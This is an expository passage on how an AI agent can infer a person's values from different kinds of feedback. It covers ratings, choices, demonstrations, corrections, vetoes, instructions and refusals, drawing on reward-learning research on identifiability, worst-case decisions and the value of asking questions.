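| Correction | Changes the principal could make to the agent's plan | Candidates under which another change, or none, is better | Knowing how to improve the plan |
| Veto | Stop the agent or let it continue | Candidates under which continuing is better | Attention at the right moment |
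| Proxy reward | Reward functions a designer could have written | Candidates under which another proxy works better in training | Technical skill |
| Instruction | Actions the principal could name | Candidates under which another instruction is better | Knowing a good action |
| Description | Statements about what is good or bad | Candidates that contradict the statement | Knowing one's values in general terms |
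| Refusal | Answer or decline | Nothing, unless refusals are likelier under some candidates | Very little |

### Ratings, choices and gambles

A rating of 10 for plan A would rule out u2 and also show how good A is. If people could give accurate ratings, the agent would hardly need any other kind of question, but they find this hard. In small laboratory tests of a dialogue system for a robotic wheelchair, Doshi and Roy often found it difficult to explain to users how to enter scores that would produce the desired behaviour (*Learning User Models with Limited Reinforcement*).

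The agent may also misinterpret scores. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward or punish a robot for how well it does relative to their expectations. They may praise a beginner robot for a clumsy performance but reprimand an experienced robot for the same one. Jeon and colleagues therefore interpret approval as a comparison, meaning that the robot's behaviour was at least as good as the person expected.

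Choosing between two outcomes is easier, but the answer contains less information. Suppose the robot crossing the room offers two paths to the same goal, one over the rug and one around it. If the owner picks the path around the rug, the robot can discard every candidate value function that rewards walking on rugs. It learns nothing about how much reaching the goal matters, because both paths reach it.

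A choice also shows which of two outcomes the principal prefers, but not by how much. Suppose the principal prefers A to C and C to B. If the agent sets A at 10 and B at 0, C could be anywhere in between. Its exact value matters when outcomes are uncertain. A plan with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of B is worth 7, so the agent should choose it over a guaranteed C if C is worth 6, but not if C is worth 9.

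The standard gamble, which doctors used with the imaginary pill, measures this distance. The agent offers the principal a choice between C for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and B otherwise. It varies p until she is indifferent. If u1 is her value function, this happens when

p × 10 + (1 − p) × 0 = 6, so p = 0.6

An agent that hears "60%" and knows she prefers A to B can therefore place C at 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. The endpoints are a convention, but C's position between them is a fact about her. If u2 is her value function, the gamble is worth 10 × (1 − p), and she is indifferent at 40%, so the agent also learns from her answer which candidate is true. It needs the list of candidates or a separate comparison of A with B, because "60%" would also fit someone who prefers B and values C at 4.

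The method assumes that the principal values a gamble at the average of its outcomes. If she also dislikes uncertainty for its own sake, she will insist on better odds. She might say 75%, and the agent would then wrongly place C at 7.5.

Doshi and Roy found a way to ask about risk in ordinary language. Their wheelchair might tell the user that it thinks she "definitely" wants to go to the printer, and ask whether to set off. When it is less certain, it says "may" instead. A cautious user may answer yes to the first version and no to the second, and the wheelchair can then ask whether it should confirm the destination first. If she wants it to confirm even when it is 90% sure, she must consider a wrong trip more than ten times as bad as an extra question, because going at once carries a 10% risk of a wrong trip. The wording conveys the probability only roughly, and Doshi and Roy acknowledge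 that users can't know how uncertain the wheelchair is.

### Demonstrations, corrections and vetoes

A demonstration can provide as much information as many comparisons, because the person chose it over everything else they could have done. If the owner walks around the rug to the goal, the robot can discard candidates that reward walking on the rug, dirtying it or staying away from the goal. In the three-plan example, a principal who carries out A herself in effect chooses it over both B and C.

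This inference can fail badly when the agent is wrong about what the person could do. Suppose the principal carries out C because A and B both need a key she has lost, and the agent doesn't know about the key. C is not the best plan under u1 or u2, so an agent that interprets her choice strictly rules out both, and the feasible set is empty.

The agent can instead assume only that the demonstrated behaviour is worth at most t less than the best possible behaviour. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) lists this version among its types of feedback. With t = 4, carrying out C is consistent with both candidates, since C is worth exactly 4 less than the best plan under each. The agent no longer rules out the true candidate, but it learns nothing from the demonstration.

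Corrections suit a principal who can't do the whole task but can see how to improve the agent's attempt. Suppose she pushes a robot's arm away from a vase. The push directly changes only one point of the movement, so the robot has to infer the whole path she had in mind. Jeon and colleagues do this by bending the rest of the path smoothly, with its start and end fixed. The robot can interpret the push strictly, as the best of all the pushes she could have given, or more cautiously, as showing only that the new path is better than the old one. The cautious interpretation is safer if she was making a quick fix.

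A veto requires even less of the principal. Suppose stopping is worth 3 under both candidates, and the principal stops the agent after it starts plan B. Under u2, B is worth 10 and she would have let the agent continue, so the veto rules out u2. With a longer list of plans, though, the agent would know only that B was worse than stopping and would still have to ask what to do instead. Letting the agent continue is also an answer, but only if she was watching and understood what it was about to do.

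### Reward functions as answers

When a designer writes a reward function, the agent can treat it as an answer to the question "What should I maximise?" Designers usually try out a reward function in a few training settings and keep it if the agent behaves well there. Jeon and colleagues, following earlier work on "inverse reward design", therefore treat the written function as a *proxy reward*. It is evidence that the behaviour it produced in those settings scores well on the true target, but it provides little evidence about situations the designer never tried.

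One example is a robot arm that must balance efficient movement, distance from a person and distance from a table. The robot starts with 1,371 candidate weightings of the three. A designer supplies a proxy that weights them equally and works well in two training layouts. Many candidates are consistent with that choice, and in two new layouts some of them bring the arm too close to the person. The robot then asks the designer to improve one path and to compare two others. All the candidates that remain after these answers produce the best path in all four layouts. The designer in this example makes no mistakes, so it shows how the answers combine but not how well the method works with real designers.

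To combine reliable answers, the agent takes the overlap of the sets they allow as the new feasible set. If the answers are unreliable, it multiplies their probabilities under each candidate, provided the errors in different answers are independent once the target is fixed.

### Instructions and descriptions

Free text fits the same framework, where the options are the things the speaker could have said. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could comply by never moving. But someone who wanted it to stay still would probably have said so, and a robot that considers what else she could have said can infer that she wants it to get somewhere without entering the water. Linguists call this *pragmatic* interpretation, as opposed to literal.

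People can also use words to convey different kinds of information. Henrik might give his agent an instruction, such as "Buy the tomato soup", or describe what he values, such as "I want to avoid salt". The instruction settles today's purchase but doesn't help if the soup is sold out, while the description applies to everything in the shop.

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, worked out when each is more useful. In their game, a guide advises a tourist who is picking mushrooms. There are nine kinds, which differ in colour and texture, and each colour and texture adds to or subtracts from a mushroom's value. The guide can name a mushroom to take or state the value of one feature, such as "spotted is +1". The guide sees the tourist's first patch but not the later ones. If the tourist will make H picks in all, the value of a message is:

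(1/H) × expected value of the pick in the visible patch + (1 − 1/H) × expected value of a pick in an average patch

In simulations, instructions were better when the tourist would make only one pick, and descriptions were better over longer trips. The advantage of instructions on a single pick was small when a patch had three mushrooms, because one well-chosen description often identified the best one. The advantage grew when the patch had more mushrooms.

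Sumers and colleagues then asked people to be the guide. They excluded participants who failed comprehension or attention checks. The remaining 99 gave 2,772 pieces of advice to tourists who would make one, two or four picks. They mostly gave instructions to tourists making one pick and descriptions to the others, as the model predicted.

The researchers also tested how an agent should interpret this advice. A literal agent takes the named mushroom if it is there and otherwise picks at random. A pragmatic agent infers which feature values would have made this message helpful to send and how far ahead the guide was thinking. In future patches, the literal agent averaged 0.79 per pick and the pragmatic agent averaged 0.94.

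All of this gain came from instructions. Pragmatic interpretation added 0.42 per pick when the message was an instruction and lost 0.07 when it was a description. In the model, guides exaggerate when that would lead to better picks, for instance by calling a +1 feature +2, but nearly all the descriptions people gave were true. So the agent did better to infer the preferences behind an instruction but interpret a description literally.

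The advice also helped agents that then learned from experience. After 25 picks, an agent that learned alone had a total regret of 12.14, compared with 9.55 for an agent that started from a pragmatic interpretation of a single message. The participants chose from menus of 25 messages whose meanings were fixed in advance. In open-ended conversation, which language models can now conduct, an agent would also have to work out what the words refer to.

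### Refusals, and the choice of how to answer

A principal may also decline to answer. Jeon and colleagues' list of feedback types doesn't include refusals, but their method could be extended by adding "decline to answer" to the options and having the agent estimate how likely it is under each candidate. If the principal is equally likely to refuse whatever she values, because she is busy or finds the question intrusive, the probability cancels in Bayes' rule and the agent learns nothing about the target from the refusal.

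A refusal to answer is informative if people refuse more often when they see little difference between the options. Suppose the agent adds a third candidate, u3, which assigns 5 to both A and B and 6 to C, and starts with all three candidates equally likely. It asks "A or B?" and believes the principal would refuse half the time under u3 but only a tenth of the time under u1 or u2. If she refuses, the probability of u3 rises from 0.33 to 0.71. The agent still chooses C, but learning which candidate is correct would now add only 1.1 to its expected value, compared with 2.7 before, so it has less reason to press her.

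She may also have refused because she has never weighed what A offers against what B offers and so has no answer. This could look exactly like indifference, but one way to tell the two apart is to make A slightly better and ask again, as with the student whose salary rise didn't help her choose between medicine and music.

When a person can respond in several ways, the type of response she chooses is also evidence of what she values. Jeon and colleagues simulated a robot moving towards a goal near lava, with a person who could either correct its path or switch it off. If every possible correction led through the lava, she switched it off. The robot became more confident that lava was bad if it took into account that she could have corrected it instead. But when the simulated person picked her type of response at random, a robot that assumed she had chosen it carefully drew false conclusions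 and had high regret.

### Which kind of answer teaches most

Jeon and colleagues compared demonstrations with choices between two paths in simulated grid worlds, using a simulated person who never made mistakes and averaging over 50 hidden reward functions. The robot learned a lot from demonstrations at first, but then the gains levelled off. Choices took longer but eventually gave a more precise estimate. A robot that could ask for either did best by starting with demonstrations and refining its estimate with choices.

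Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, ran a broader comparison, with six types of feedback in ten simulated environments. Six of these involved walking, running or swimming bodies, one a robot arm and three driving. For each type, a program generated 10,000 answers from the true reward function or from policies already trained on it:

- Ratings scored clips of up to 50 steps from 1 to 10.
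- Comparisons said which of two clips was better and left out pairs that were nearly equal.
- Demonstrations were clips of expert behaviour, which the learner contrasted with random behaviour.
- Corrections paired a clip with an expert's better attempt from the same starting point.
- Descriptions gave the average reward for a group of similar situations and actions.
- Descriptive preferences said which of two such groups was better.

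The researchers trained a reward model on each type of feedback and then trained an agent to maximise the learned reward. They repeated this with five sets of feedback. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best agents, although demonstrations did best in the swimming environment. Descriptions were also the most robust to added errors. In three environments, some types of feedback produced agents as good as the experts. In other environments, agents trained on the learned rewards did much worse than agents trained on the true reward.

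These results are good evidence that comparisons, the usual choice in practice, have no general advantage when answers of every type are equally easy to get. They are weaker evidence for asking people for descriptions, because each simulated description gave the true average reward for a narrow set of situations as a number. That is far more information than a choice between two clips conveys, and few people could supply it. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that such descriptions would be hard to collect from people, and that the errors they added may not resemble human ones.

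In the same study, a learned reward function for a simulated four-legged walker closely matched the true one but still produced a poor agent. With a simulated humanoid, the match was weaker, but the agents came close to expert performance. Errors about behaviour an agent would never choose may not affect its performance, while a small error about its best options can do serious harm. Averaging all six reward models worked as well as the best single type for one running robot, but no better than the average single type for a two-legged walker. Having more kinds of answer doesn't guarantee a better estimate, especially if the answers disagree.

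### When two kinds of answer conflict

People's answers can disagree systematically. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, designed pairs of bets with about the same average payoff. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

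In the first experiment, 173 students chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each one for. No money changed hands. If a person has a single value function, the bet she chooses should also get the higher price. But 127 of the students (73%) put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

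Random slips can't easily explain this, because they should produce reversals in both directions. Across the six pairs that Lichtenstein and Slovic analysed, students chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher 42.5% of the time. The opposite happened only 3.1% of the time. They also tried to fit a model in which each person has one true ranking and misreports it at a fixed rate in each task, but the equations had no real solution for any of their three experiments.

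Their explanation is that people use the information differently in the two tasks. To set a price, they start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little, which inflates the price of the long shot. When they choose between bets, they have no such starting point. A second experiment with 49 pairs supported this. The size of the possible winnings affected people's prices but not their choices, while the possible losses affected their choices but not their prices. Reversals were less common here, where people gave buying prices, but most participants still reversed more often in the predicted direction than in the other.

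The third experiment used real money, detailed instructions and three rounds of questions, with reminders of earlier answers. Of 14 participants, six reversed every time they had chosen the safe bet, and another five sometimes did. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

Economists were sceptical. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) say they designed their experiments to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. But Collins and James (2015) note that the effect survived Grether and Plott's changes to the method, and that Cox and Grether eventually made reversals less common. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Cox and Grether studied the effects of incentives, repetition and feedback, and still found reversals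 in the first round of a market experiment.

Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed a man who chose a safe bet over a long shot three times. But his final prices were 400 points for the safe bet and 550 for the long shot. The safe bet could win 400 points and the long shot 1,600, though they were worth almost the same on average, 386 and 385 points. When asked, he said he was satisfied with his bids and choices.

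If the agent treats these answers as hard constraints, the feasible set is empty. The man's choices require the safe bet to be at least as good as the long shot, but his prices require it to be worse, assuming he prefers more points to fewer. The agent can infer from this that something in its answer model is wrong. It should not act on both answers, because it would then buy the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet and sell that for 400, losing 150 of the man's points each time.

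If the agent treats the conflict as random error, it can become confident in a conclusion that depends on which kind of question it happened to ask more often. Suppose it uses the same Boltzmann model for both kinds of answer, and one answer of either kind would move it from 50% to 73% confidence. After three choices for the safe bet and six prices that favour the long shot, it would be 95% sure that the person prefers the long shot. After six such choices and three such prices, it would be 95% sure of the opposite.

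A better approach is to model the answers to each kind of question separately. The experiments suggest that people's prices equal their real valuation plus some fraction k of the possible winnings. The man's two prices differ by 150 points and the possible winnings by 1,200, so any k above 1/8 makes his prices agree with his choices. The agent could estimate k from other people's answers, but it would be assuming that the prices are biased and the choices are sound. The opposite assumption could fit the data just as well, so the agent can't tell from the answers which is right.

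The agent can also show the person that their answers conflict. Lichtenstein and Slovic did this with 11 participants. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing how someone could exploit them for points. The other two insisted that their original answers reflected their true feelings. The interviewers pressed harder when participants held out, so some who changed their answers may have simply given in.

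How much effort the agent should put into resolving the conflict depends on the decision it has to make. If it only has to pick one of the man's two bets to play, either will do, since their average payoffs differ by a single point. If it has to buy bets for him, relying on his stated price of 550 could mean paying 165 points more for the long shot than it returns on average. Before paying that much, the agent should offer him a direct choice between the bet and various sums of money.

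## What correct answers leave undetermined

Lichtenstein and Slovic's participants gave answers that no single value function could fit. But even if the principal has one fixed value function and answers every question without error, several candidate value functions may still fit all the answers the agent receives.

Lazzati and Metelli write the feasible set F as an intersection, where R1 contains every value function consistent with the first answer, R2 every function consistent with the second, and so on:

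F = R1 ∩ R2 ∩ … ∩ Rn

Another correct answer can shrink F, the set of value functions consistent with the answers so far, or leave it unchanged, but it never removes the true target. If F contains any other value function, the target is only partially identifiable from those answers.

In the three-plan example, u1 gives plans A, B and C the values 10, 0 and 6. Another candidate, u4, gives them 10, 0 and 1. Both functions rank A first, C second and B last, so no choice between two plans can show which one is correct. But a coin toss between A and B is worth 5 under both, so C is better than the toss under u1 and worse under u4. Only a question about risk, such as the standard gamble, would distinguish the two functions.

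If the agent only has to carry out one of the three plans, it doesn't need to know which function is the person's, because A is best under both. In another decision, the same gap in its knowledge can lead it to a worse choice.

### Changes to the target that leave the answers the same

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how large this gap is for the main kinds of data, assuming an unlimited supply of each. Two reward functions are indistinguishable from a kind of data if both would produce exactly the same data. The ambiguity is harmless for a given use if indistinguishable functions always lead to the same result:

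if data(R1) = data(R2), then result(R1) = result(R2)

Four changes to a reward function matter most in their results:

- *Scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- *Potential shaping* gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the rate at which the agent discounts later rewards. Ignoring discounting, this is like paying a robot 5 for entering the hall and charging it 5 for leaving, which cancels out on any path through the hall.
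- *Redistribution* moves reward between the possible results of one action and keeps the average the same.
- *Masking* changes the reward for steps that the agent can never take.

| Data, in unlimited supply | Changes that leave the data the same | Enough to find a best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations by a perfect expert | Any change that keeps the same actions best | Yes |
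| Demonstrations with Boltzmann errors | Shaping, redistribution, masking | Yes |
| Exact total scores for whole episodes | Shaping that adds nothing to any total, masking | Yes |
| Boltzmann choices between whole episodes | Shaping that adds the same amount to every total, masking | Yes |
| Boltzmann choices between fragments of episodes | Masking of impossible steps only | Yes |
| Errorless choices between gambles over episodes | Shaping that adds the same amount to every total, scaling, masking | Yes |
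| Errorless choices between whole episodes | The same as for gambles, and sometimes more | Not always |

The first row assumes an expert who takes every best action at least some of the time. Unless the expert tries every action, this assumption excludes the reward function that is zero everywhere, which Ng and Russell found would fit any behaviour. If the agent sees only the states the expert visits, rewards in other states are almost unconstrained.

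Most of the ambiguity is therefore harmless for an agent that will act in the environment where it learned. The exception is the ambiguity left by errorless choices between whole episodes, which reveal only how the person ranks the episodes. A ranking is not enough to choose between actions with uncertain results, as u1 and u4 show.

A reward function that fits all of a person's choices in one environment can still lead a robot to choose badly in another. Suppose a shortcut across the room leaves the rug clean half the time and dirty half the time. The owner's reward function gives +4 for a clean rug and −4 for a dirty one, so the shortcut is worth 0 on average, and she takes a safe route worth 1. A function with the two signs swapped also makes the shortcut worth 0, so it fits all her demonstrations. In a new house, the shortcut dirties the rug nine times in ten, which makes it worth −3.2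 by her true values but +3.2 by the swapped function. A robot that learned the swapped function takes the shortcut and, by her true values, does 4.2 worse than the safe route.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If redistribution leaves the data unchanged and an action's outcomes have different probabilities in the new environment, then for any average value, some reward function fits the data and gives the action that value there. The proof requires rewards that depend on each step's outcome, as the owner's do.

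Asking the owner a different kind of question, such as to compare an episode that ended with a clean rug with one that ended with a dirty rug, would settle the matter. Skalse and colleagues show that combining two kinds of data reduces the ambiguity when each rules out something the other leaves open. Most kinds of data leave similar ambiguities within one environment, though, so varying the task may help more than varying the question.

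Researchers often remove the ambiguity by convention instead. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes all the reward functions that would produce the same Boltzmann-style behaviour and uses a normalisation rule to select one. This makes the estimate unique but adds no information about the owner, so the selected function could still be wrong about the new house.

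### What a principal's mistakes can reveal

According to the table, choices with Boltzmann errors leave less undetermined than choices with no errors at all. The reason is that the frequency of the errors depends on how much is at stake. If a principal picks x over y with frequency p, rearranging the Boltzmann formula gives:

u(x) − u(y) = (1/β) × ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

With β = 0.1, a principal picks A over C about 60% of the time if her target is u1 and about 71% of the time if it is u4, so an agent that could ask often enough would learn which target she has. An errorless principal picks A every time in both cases, so her answers to this question don't distinguish the two targets.

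The agent can learn the strength of the principal's preferences from her errors only if it knows how those errors arise. It must know β, because doubling β and halving every value gives the same answer frequencies. It must also be right to assume that errors become rarer as the stakes rise. If the principal instead gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, whatever the question, as in Boutilier's model, she picks A over C 90% of the time under both u1 and u4. The agent then learns nothing from her errors about how strongly she prefers A.

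The agent could notice that its model doesn't fit. Under the Boltzmann model, odds of 9 to 1 for A over C and 9 to 1 for C over B imply odds of 81 to 1 for A over B, or about 99%, but this principal picks A over B only 90% of the time. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that some set of scores fits the frequencies exactly if and only if the logarithms of the odds add up to zero around every cycle of options.

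Passing the test doesn't show that the scores measure what the principal values. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* points out that a habit of favouring concise answers or familiar formats can also pass the test, and the fitted scores will then include that habit. Distinguishing such habits from values requires a different kind of assumption.

Without any assumption about errors, how often a person picks each option doesn't even reveal which one is better. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) explain in *Time Will Tell* that the errors may be lopsided. Suppose a principal's feelings fluctuate, so that x seems better by 1 point on 80% of occasions and y seems better by 9 points on the other 20%. She usually picks x, even though y is better by 1 point on average.

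They propose using response times, since people tend to decide faster when the difference is larger. In this example, the choices of y would all be faster than the choices of x, which would give the lopsidedness away. Let p, which is above one half, be the share of choices that go to x. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that x is at least as good as y if, at every time t,

(fraction of y choices made by t) ≤ [p ÷ (1 − p)] × (fraction of x choices made by t)

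The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution, but it requires the link between response speed and preference strength to hold. *ResponseRank*, a method from 2025, uses signals such as response times to train reward models. On synthetic data, it recovered differences in value better than the usual fit to choices alone, though that fit also recovered them to some degree.

Strong preferences are the hardest to measure. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) compares fixing an obvious spelling error in an answer to replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. People would choose the better version nearly 100% of the time in both cases, so the Boltzmann model treats the two improvements as equally important. Small errors in such frequencies also have large effects on the model's predictions. In an example based on figures from *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness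 of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024), people pick x over z 99% of the time and y over z 98% of the time, so the model predicts that they will pick x over y 67% of the time. If the first figure were also 98%, the prediction would fall to 50%.

Preference datasets typically contain only one comparison for each pair, as *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* notes, so the agent can seldom measure how often the person prefers one option to the other. A reward model has to infer the strength of a preference by pooling answers about different pairs, which makes its estimates depend even more on the assumed form of the person's errors.

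### Acting when several targets remain

An agent may have to act before it can shrink the feasible set further. According to Lazzati and Metelli, most existing methods pick an arbitrary function from the set and act as if it were the target. In the three-plan example, if the agent had to act before asking any questions, such a method would adopt u1 or u2 and carry out A or B, risking a loss of 10.

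They propose to look at the worst case instead. For each action, the agent works out how much it would lose under every function in the feasible set and notes the largest loss. It then takes the action whose largest loss is smallest:

choose x to minimise: max over u in F of [best achievable value under u − value of x under u]

| Plan | Loss if u1 is the target | Loss if u2 is the target | Worst loss |
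|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The agent carries out C, so it will lose no more than 4. Lazzati and Metelli call this smallest worst-case loss the *uninformativeness* of the answers for the decision. If 4 is too much to risk, the agent needs another answer.

C also had the highest expected value when u1 and u2 were equally likely, but the expected-value and worst-case rules can lead to different choices. If the agent has good reason to give u1 a probability of 0.9, plan A has an expected value of 9 and C has 6. The worst-case rule still selects C because it ignores probabilities. It suits an agent with no defensible prior, since an agent that has one would be discarding that information.

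The agent could instead act on the average of the functions in the feasible set, which *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, also from 2025, calls the centroid. The average of u1 and u2 gives A, B and C the values 5, 5 and 6, so the agent again picks C, even though this average is not one of the candidates. Averaging requires a rule for weighting the functions, which brings back the need for a prior.

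The worst-case approach can also show that an ambiguity hardly matters. Lazzati and Metelli give an example with three actions and two candidate value functions. The first candidate assigns the actions values of 1, 0 and 0, and the second assigns them 1 − Δ, 1 and 0. The best action differs between the two, so the data fail the test that Skalse and colleagues use. But if Δ is 0.1, an agent that takes the first action loses at most 0.1. Lazzati and Metelli mistakenly suggest that mixing the first two actions equally would be even better, but that mixture would lose 0.5 on average under the first candidate. The best mixture takes the second action one time in eleven, which lowers the average loss under the worse of the two candidates to about 0.09.

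Suppose the agent must choose between C and the coin toss, and the candidates are u1 and u4. Choosing C could lose 4 and choosing the toss could lose only 1, so the agent should toss. But if the agent knows only that the principal ranks A above C and C above B, C could be worth anything between 0 and 10. Either choice could then lose up to 5, and a question about risk is worth much more than in the first case.

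Lazzati and Metelli also tested the approach in a small simulation. Alice attaches hidden values of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 to three objects on a road. The task was to estimate how much she prefers a driver who always steers right to one who always steers left. The true figure was 0.39. Six simulated answers (a demonstration and five comparisons) left every figure from −0.62 to 1.02 possible, so they didn't settle which driver she prefers. The worst-case method gives the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. An arbitrary function from the feasible set could have been wrong by as much as 1.64.

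Comparing losses under different candidates requires a common scale. If we multiply every value in u2 by 10, A, B and C are worth 0, 100 and 60, and an errorless principal would still give the same answers, even about gambles. But choosing C could now lose 40, while choosing B could lose only 10, so the worst-case rule switches from C to B. Maximizing expected value across the candidates also depends on the scale. The scale stops mattering once the agent has settled on a single function. Lazzati and Metelli keep every reward between 0 and 1. Some such convention is unavoidable, and the agent can't tell from the principal's choices whether it is the right one.

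### How close the estimate has to be

Once the agent has heard enough to form a single estimate of the value function, the earlier 2ε limit applies to its loss. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a similar limit for tasks with many steps. However, the raw difference between two value functions can be misleadingly large, because rescaling every value changes the numbers but not the decisions.

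*STARC*, a 2023 framework, defines distances between reward functions that avoid this. The distance is zero exactly when two functions rank all policies in the same order, and it gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret. But calculating it requires the true reward function, so it is more useful to researchers testing a learning method in simulation than to an agent checking its own estimate.

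A developer can usually measure the average error on data like the training data, but this error can be tiny while the regret is large. Suppose u1 is the target and the learned function is correct about A and C but gives B a value of 15 instead of 0. If B makes up 1% of the data, the average error is only 0.15, but the agent picks B and loses 10. If B makes up 0.1%, the average error falls to 0.015 and the agent still loses 10.

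The error on any one option can be as large as the average error divided by that option's share of the data. This gives a guarantee:

regret ≤ average error ÷ share of the best option + average error ÷ share of the chosen option

A low average error therefore ensures low regret only if the data cover both options well. Optimisation makes good coverage harder, because it tends to lead the agent away from the data. In a traffic example from *Correlated Proxies* (2024), an agent that maximised an imperfect reward function made cars stop indefinitely on on-ramps, which human drivers rarely do. The paper proposes keeping the agent close to situations that an existing, trusted policy already visits, and proves a lower bound on the true improvement for an agent restricted in this way.

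*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a little coverage can help. In one simulation, an agent picks from eight actions in two groups of four, and only the choice of group affects the reward. One learner fitted noisy scores, and the other fitted the differences between scores given in the same situation. When the data for each situation came from only one group, those differences contained only noise. The second learner's regret was 0.84 higher than the first's, which is about what an agent would lose by picking a group at random. When 2% of the data came from the other group, the gap shrank to 0.004.

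Lee and colleagues added an offset to the scores that depended on the situation, as if some situations had a more generous grader. The learner that fitted differences between scores then usually did better than the one that fitted the scores themselves, because subtracting one score from another cancels the offset.

More data of the same kind may not help at all. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove this with four actions, which could be four soups that Henrik's agent might buy. Salt is worth −1 to him and herbs are worth 0.1:

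| Soup | True value | How often the agent asks about it |
|---|---|---|
| Salt and herbs | −0.9 | n − 1 times, against salt only |
| Salt only | −1 | In every question |
| Neither | 0 | Once, against salt only |
| Herbs only | 0.1 | Never |

Henrik answers with Boltzmann errors (β = 1), so there is a 27% chance that he picks the salty soup in the one question that compares it with the plain soup. If he does, the agent's best-fitting estimate treats salt as good, and the agent then usually buys a salty soup, which is at least 1 point worse than the soup with herbs only. The other n − 1 answers can't correct the mistake, because both soups in those questions contain salt. Zhu and colleagues show that the average loss stays above 0.1 however large n becomes, even as the estimate becomes more accurate on the questions the agent asks. If Henrik made no errors, he would answer the salt question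 correctly, but an agent that never asked it would still learn nothing about salt.

Their solution is to make the agent pessimistic: it works out which values are still plausible given the data and judges each option by the lowest of them. It has learned a lot about herbs and almost nothing about salt, so it lowers its estimates of both salty soups and buys the one with herbs only. With this change, the loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

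The result depends on the baseline the agent measures each soup against, because comparisons reveal only differences. Zhu and colleagues recommend using the option that appears most often in the data as a rule of thumb. In their own example, that would be the soup with salt only. Adding herbs is the only improvement on that soup the agent can be sure of, so a pessimistic agent would buy the soup with salt and herbs and lose 1 point. Pessimism works here only if the baseline is a soup without salt.

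An agent that can still ask questions doesn't have to rely on the baseline. Zhu and colleagues note that it can look for the pair of options whose difference its data cover worst and ask about that pair next. Here it would ask Henrik again whether he prefers the salty soup or the plain one.

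## Choosing questions and counting how many are needed

Henrik's agent would ask about the salty soup and the plain one because its data cover that pair worst. This rule of thumb doesn't account for how the agent will use the answer. If the shop had only salty soups in stock, the pair would still be the least explored, but Henrik's answer wouldn't affect what the agent bought. An agent that can ask only a few questions has to compare how useful the answers would be and know when to stop.

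### What an answer is worth

The value of information of a query is the expected value of the agent's best decision after it hears the answer, minus the expected value of its best decision now:

VOI(query) = [sum over answers a of P(a) × max over d of E(d | a)] − max over d of E(d)

E(d) is the average of EU(d, u) over the candidates for u, weighted by the agent's current probabilities. E(d | a) is the same average after the agent has updated on answer a.

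In the three-plan example, a perfectly reliable answer to "A or B?" was worth 4. Suppose instead that the principal names the better plan with probability r, which is at least one half. If she says A, the agent's probability for u1 becomes r, so plan A is worth 10r and plan C is still worth 6. If she says B, the same holds for plan B. Either way, the agent can secure the larger of 10r and 6. It could already get 6 without asking, so:

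VOI = 10r − 6 if r is above 0.6, and 0 otherwise

At r = 0.9, the question is worth 3. At r = 0.55, the answer still shifts the agent's beliefs a little, but the agent does C whatever the answer is, so the question is worth nothing.

The formula also ranks questions. With Boltzmann errors and β = 0.1, the principal answers "A or B?" correctly about 73% of the time, and the question is worth 1.3. "A or C?" is worth only 0.2, because those two plans are closer in value under both candidates and she makes more mistakes.

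The value of information can't be negative if the agent's answer model is right, since the agent can always ignore the answer, but asking can do harm if the model is wrong. For example, an agent that believes r is 0.9 when r is really 0.55 will carry out whichever plan the principal names. It will get 5.5 on average, when it could have had 6 by not asking.

### When to stop

If the agent can measure the burden of a question in the same units as the value of its decisions, it should keep asking as long as VOI exceeds that burden. This stopping rule follows because acting now yields the value of the current best plan, while asking first yields that value plus VOI, minus the burden.

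Let r be 0.9 and let each question cost 1. The first question is worth 3, so the agent asks it. Suppose the principal says A. Plan A is now worth 9, and an agent certain of the target would get 10. All further questions together can add at most 1, which is the cost of asking just one, so the agent stops and carries out plan A. Asking "A or B?" a second time would have added only 0.18, even if her errors were independent.

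That ceiling of 1 is also the agent's expected regret, since there is a 10% chance that plan A is worth 0 and plan B is worth 10. Chajewska and colleagues base their stopping threshold for prenatal testing on expected regret. When expected regret is low, no further question can help much.

Looking only one question ahead can make an agent stop too early. With β = 0.03, the principal answers "A or B?" correctly 57% of the time, and a single answer is worth nothing. But if the agent asks twice and her errors are independent, two matching answers raise the probability of the plan she named to 0.65, enough for the agent to switch from C. The pair of questions is worth 0.23, so if asking each one reduces the total value by 0.05, the agent should ask both. Under the one-step rule, it would ask neither. Boutilier's method of planning whole sequences of questions avoids this mistake but requires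 much more computation.

### Information gain as a substitute

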